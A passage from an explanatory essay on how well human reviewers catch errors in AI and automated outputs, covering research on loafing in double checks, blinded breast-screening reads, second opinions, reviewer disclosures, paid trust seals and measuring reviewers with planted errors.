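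People may also search less attentively when a machine has gone first. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects. The marks covered every defect in the first three quarters of the session but omitted five in the last quarter. Students checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, compared with 4.2 for students working alone, so their false-pass rate was about 34% instead of 16%.

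Both groups uncovered almost the whole surface of the boards, took their time and rated their own effort as high, but the reviewers who worked after the robot missed twice as many defects as the other group. A manager who checked only whether reviewers had looked everywhere would not have noticed the difference.

### Hiding the first reviewer's verdict

If people check less carefully because they can see an earlier reviewer's findings, an organization can hide those findings from them. The EU's rule that two people must separately verify a biometric match depends on a similar idea.

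Cymek tested for loafing in paired inspection by having people search 320 images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E, which appeared in one image in ten. Second inspectors who could not see their partner's marks showed no sign of loafing. Pairs found about 71% of the targets, and people working alone found about 40%. In another experiment, second inspectors saw marks from a highly reliable partner, who was in fact scripted. They spent about 7 seconds on each image, compared with 9 for first inspectors. Yet when the partner stopped marking targets near the end, the second inspectors found about as many as people working alone.

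With only about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. Cymek also describes earlier research in which participants had other tasks to do at the same time, as most people who approve AI outputs at work do. In that research, second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's verdicts checked much less and missed more defects.

In England's breast cancer screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analyzed the results for 1.1 million women. When the first reader wanted to call a woman back for more tests, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if they could not see that opinion and 33.0% if they could. But when the first reader had found nothing suspicious, seeing that opinion made almost no difference to how often the second wanted to call the woman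 back.

Readers seem to have copied each other's alarms more than their all-clears. This matters because a false all-clear means a missed cancer, and the cancer detection rate was similar with and without blinding. The comparison isn't perfect, since screening centers mostly chose one method or the other and may have differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which blinded pairs found 83% of cancers and unblinded pairs found 76%. Unlike the English program, the Dutch one did not send disagreements to a third reader.

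Organizations can't always be sure that a blind review stayed blind. According to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, reporting systems in the United Kingdom let second readers unblind themselves. Someone who edits an AI's draft can't review blind at all, because they have to see the draft.

Telling reviewers who produced the work may help them correct errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four radiologists review mammograms that an AI or another radiologist had already marked. The reviewers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew the source of the marks, compared with 13.6% when they didn't.

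Even so, the second readers added little protection against missed cancers. The first reader, human or AI, missed a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader found it in 20 of them. But in 13 other readings, the second reader dismissed a cancer that the first had correctly marked. An overseer who counted only the 20 corrections would greatly overestimate the benefit.

### Showing a second opinion to the person who decides

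An organization can also show a second opinion directly to the person relying on the AI. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three online experiments in which people judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of the 20 reviews. Some participants also saw the judgment of another person, who had read the review without seeing the AI's answer.

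When these peers usually agreed with the AI, participants followed its wrong answers about 12 percentage points less often than people who saw no second opinion, but they also rejected its right answers about 6 points more often. If those effects stayed the same for other AIs, second opinions would improve people's decisions when the AI was right less than about 66% of the time and make them worse when it was right more often. The AI in the experiment was right 75% of the time. At that rate, people would make about 1.6 fewer right decisions in every 100 with second opinions, though the experiment found no significant change in accuracy.

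Participants who saw a peer agree with the AI, which is fairly similar to an endorsement, did not follow the AI more than people who saw no second opinion, and they followed its wrong answers less. The bank customers in Germany reacted very differently to a banker's approval, perhaps because the peer was an anonymous online worker with no professional standing. In the second experiment, attributing the second opinion to a person rather than another AI made no detectable difference.

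The participants probably did not read closely. The 20 reviews totaled at least 5,600 words, but the typical participant finished the whole first experiment in about three minutes. Many must have used the two opinions as a shortcut. People deciding about their own money or health might examine a disagreement instead of just trusting the AI less.

In the third experiment, participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for one, and only about a third did. Among the 31 who asked peers who usually agreed with the AI, reliance on wrong answers was 47%, compared with 61% for similar people without the option. They did not reject significantly more right answers, but the group was too small to rule out an increase. Optional second opinions take less effort than mandatory ones, but they can't help people who don't realize they need one.

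### Telling the audience what the reviewer checked

"Reviewed by a doctor" could describe a blind second diagnosis or a glance at a finished summary. A more useful statement would specify what the reviewer checked, how long she spent, what sources she had, and whether she saw the AI's answer before forming her own. For an AI summary of a consultation, it might read: "Dr. Lee spent four minutes comparing this summary with the recording. She checked the drugs and doses but not the family history."

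Researchers have tested how audiences respond to some statements of this kind. Others are only proposals:

| What the audience learns | Status |
|---|---|
| A human reviewed the output, and how AI was used | Tested together: confidence in a news outlet was higher than with a bare AI label |
| The doctor decided before seeing the AI's diagnosis | Tested: patients trusted the decision more |
| Links to sources | Tested without a human endorser: people relied less on wrong answers |
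| Which parts the reviewer checked | Proposal |
| How long the reviewer spent | Proposal |
| Which sources the reviewer consulted | Proposal |
| The reviewer's measured false-pass rate | Proposal |

A statement can raise trust without being informative. Patients preferred doctors who decided first, but in the heart-sound experiment, deciding first did not make physicians more accurate. A better test would show people outputs from a thorough review and a superficial one, with an accurate description of each review, and measure whether they relied less on the superficially reviewed outputs. Both sets should include some wrong outputs, so researchers can see whether the descriptions helped people avoid relying on them.

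A reviewer has reason to link to the documents she used instead of writing a long defense of the answer. The closest evidence comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, in which Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of AI answers, some of them wrong. Clickable sources made participants rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, while explanations made them rely more on both. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. But in another experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, people rarely clicked on the links.

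Recording how long a review took is useful mainly for exposing a bad one. Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, which showed that they had not read the files. But the students who checked circuit boards after the robot did missed defects even though they took their time, so a recorded time of ten minutes would not prove that a review was good. Similarly, *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* warns that a record of a completed double check doesn't show that the nurses checked independently and attentively.

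Detailed statements take little time to write, but they could put honest reviewers at a disadvantage. A doctor who admits she didn't check the family history may be trusted less than one who writes only "fully reviewed." A regulator or professional body could reduce that risk by requiring all reviewers to report the same items.

### What happens when endorsers choose and pay each other

Audiences also need to know how an endorser came to approve something, as trust seals on websites show. In the 2000s, websites could pay TRUSTe, an organization that certified privacy practices, and display its seal if they met its requirements. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared certified sites with others, using automated tests for spam, spyware and similar problems from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board Edelman was on. *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*,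 also by Edelman, reported that in a sample of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

TRUSTe could have gotten this result without favoring bad sites, since dubious sites have more to gain from a seal and may therefore be more likely to apply. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sites are untrustworthy, and 40 of those apply, along with 90 of the 900 trustworthy ones. If the certifier approves every trustworthy applicant and 60% of the untrustworthy ones, 24 of the 114 certified sites, or 21%, will be untrustworthy. That is lower than the 31% of applicants that were untrustworthy, but still about twice the 10% among all sites.

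The certifiers also had little reason to be strict, since they earned money for each certificate and nothing for rejecting an applicant (Edelman, 2006). TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. A competing seal, BBBOnline, had somewhat stricter requirements and did provide a modest positive signal.

TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. A rejection rate does not show whether a reviewer rejected the right applicants. TRUSTe and SiteAdvisor were also measuring different things. A site could send hundreds of emails a week, which SiteAdvisor would count against it, without breaking TRUSTe's rules. A user who took the seal as a general sign of good behavior was relying on a check that TRUSTe never claimed to make.

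An AI company can make a sign-off less informative by choosing among endorsers. Suppose it asks five experts to review a wrong result and announces only an approval. If each has a 20% chance of approving the result, independently of the others, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. The public then sees a real expert's honest opinion but doesn't learn whether the other four rejected the result. To prevent this, the company could name its reviewers in advance, pay them the same whatever they conclude, and publish every verdict.

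Unpaid endorsers can be self-selected too. People who already admire an AI system may be more likely to volunteer to review it, just as dubious websites may have been more likely to apply for a seal. An overseer can avoid this by drawing reviewers at random from a list of qualified people, though busy experts may decline.

### Making a track record visible

Edelman suggests that worthless trust seals survived partly because some users learn slowly, so a seal's early, reputable members could lend credibility to worse ones that joined later.

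People learn whom to trust faster when they can see who was right. Sah, Moore and MacCoun found in *Cheap Talk and Credibility* (2013) that people gave confident but inaccurate advisers low credibility ratings when they knew how accurate the advisers had been. When that information was unavailable or cost money, confident advisers were influential whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying performance data about advisers who seemed confident.

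An endorser who writes "fully verified" might discourage readers from looking up her record, even if she is often wrong. Publishing her false-pass rate (the share of faulty outputs she approves) in a separate report would do little to stop this, because readers would still have to look for it. The rate would need to appear beside the sign-off, along with the kinds of errors used in the audit that measured it.

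Planting known errors among the outputs measures a reviewer's quality faster than waiting for real mistakes. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, 500 outputs will contain about five errors. A reviewer who misses 20% of errors will approve about one of them, and a reviewer who misses 60% will approve about three. Even if someone eventually discovered every error, that difference could easily be luck. With 100 planted errors, the two reviewers would approve about 20 and 60.
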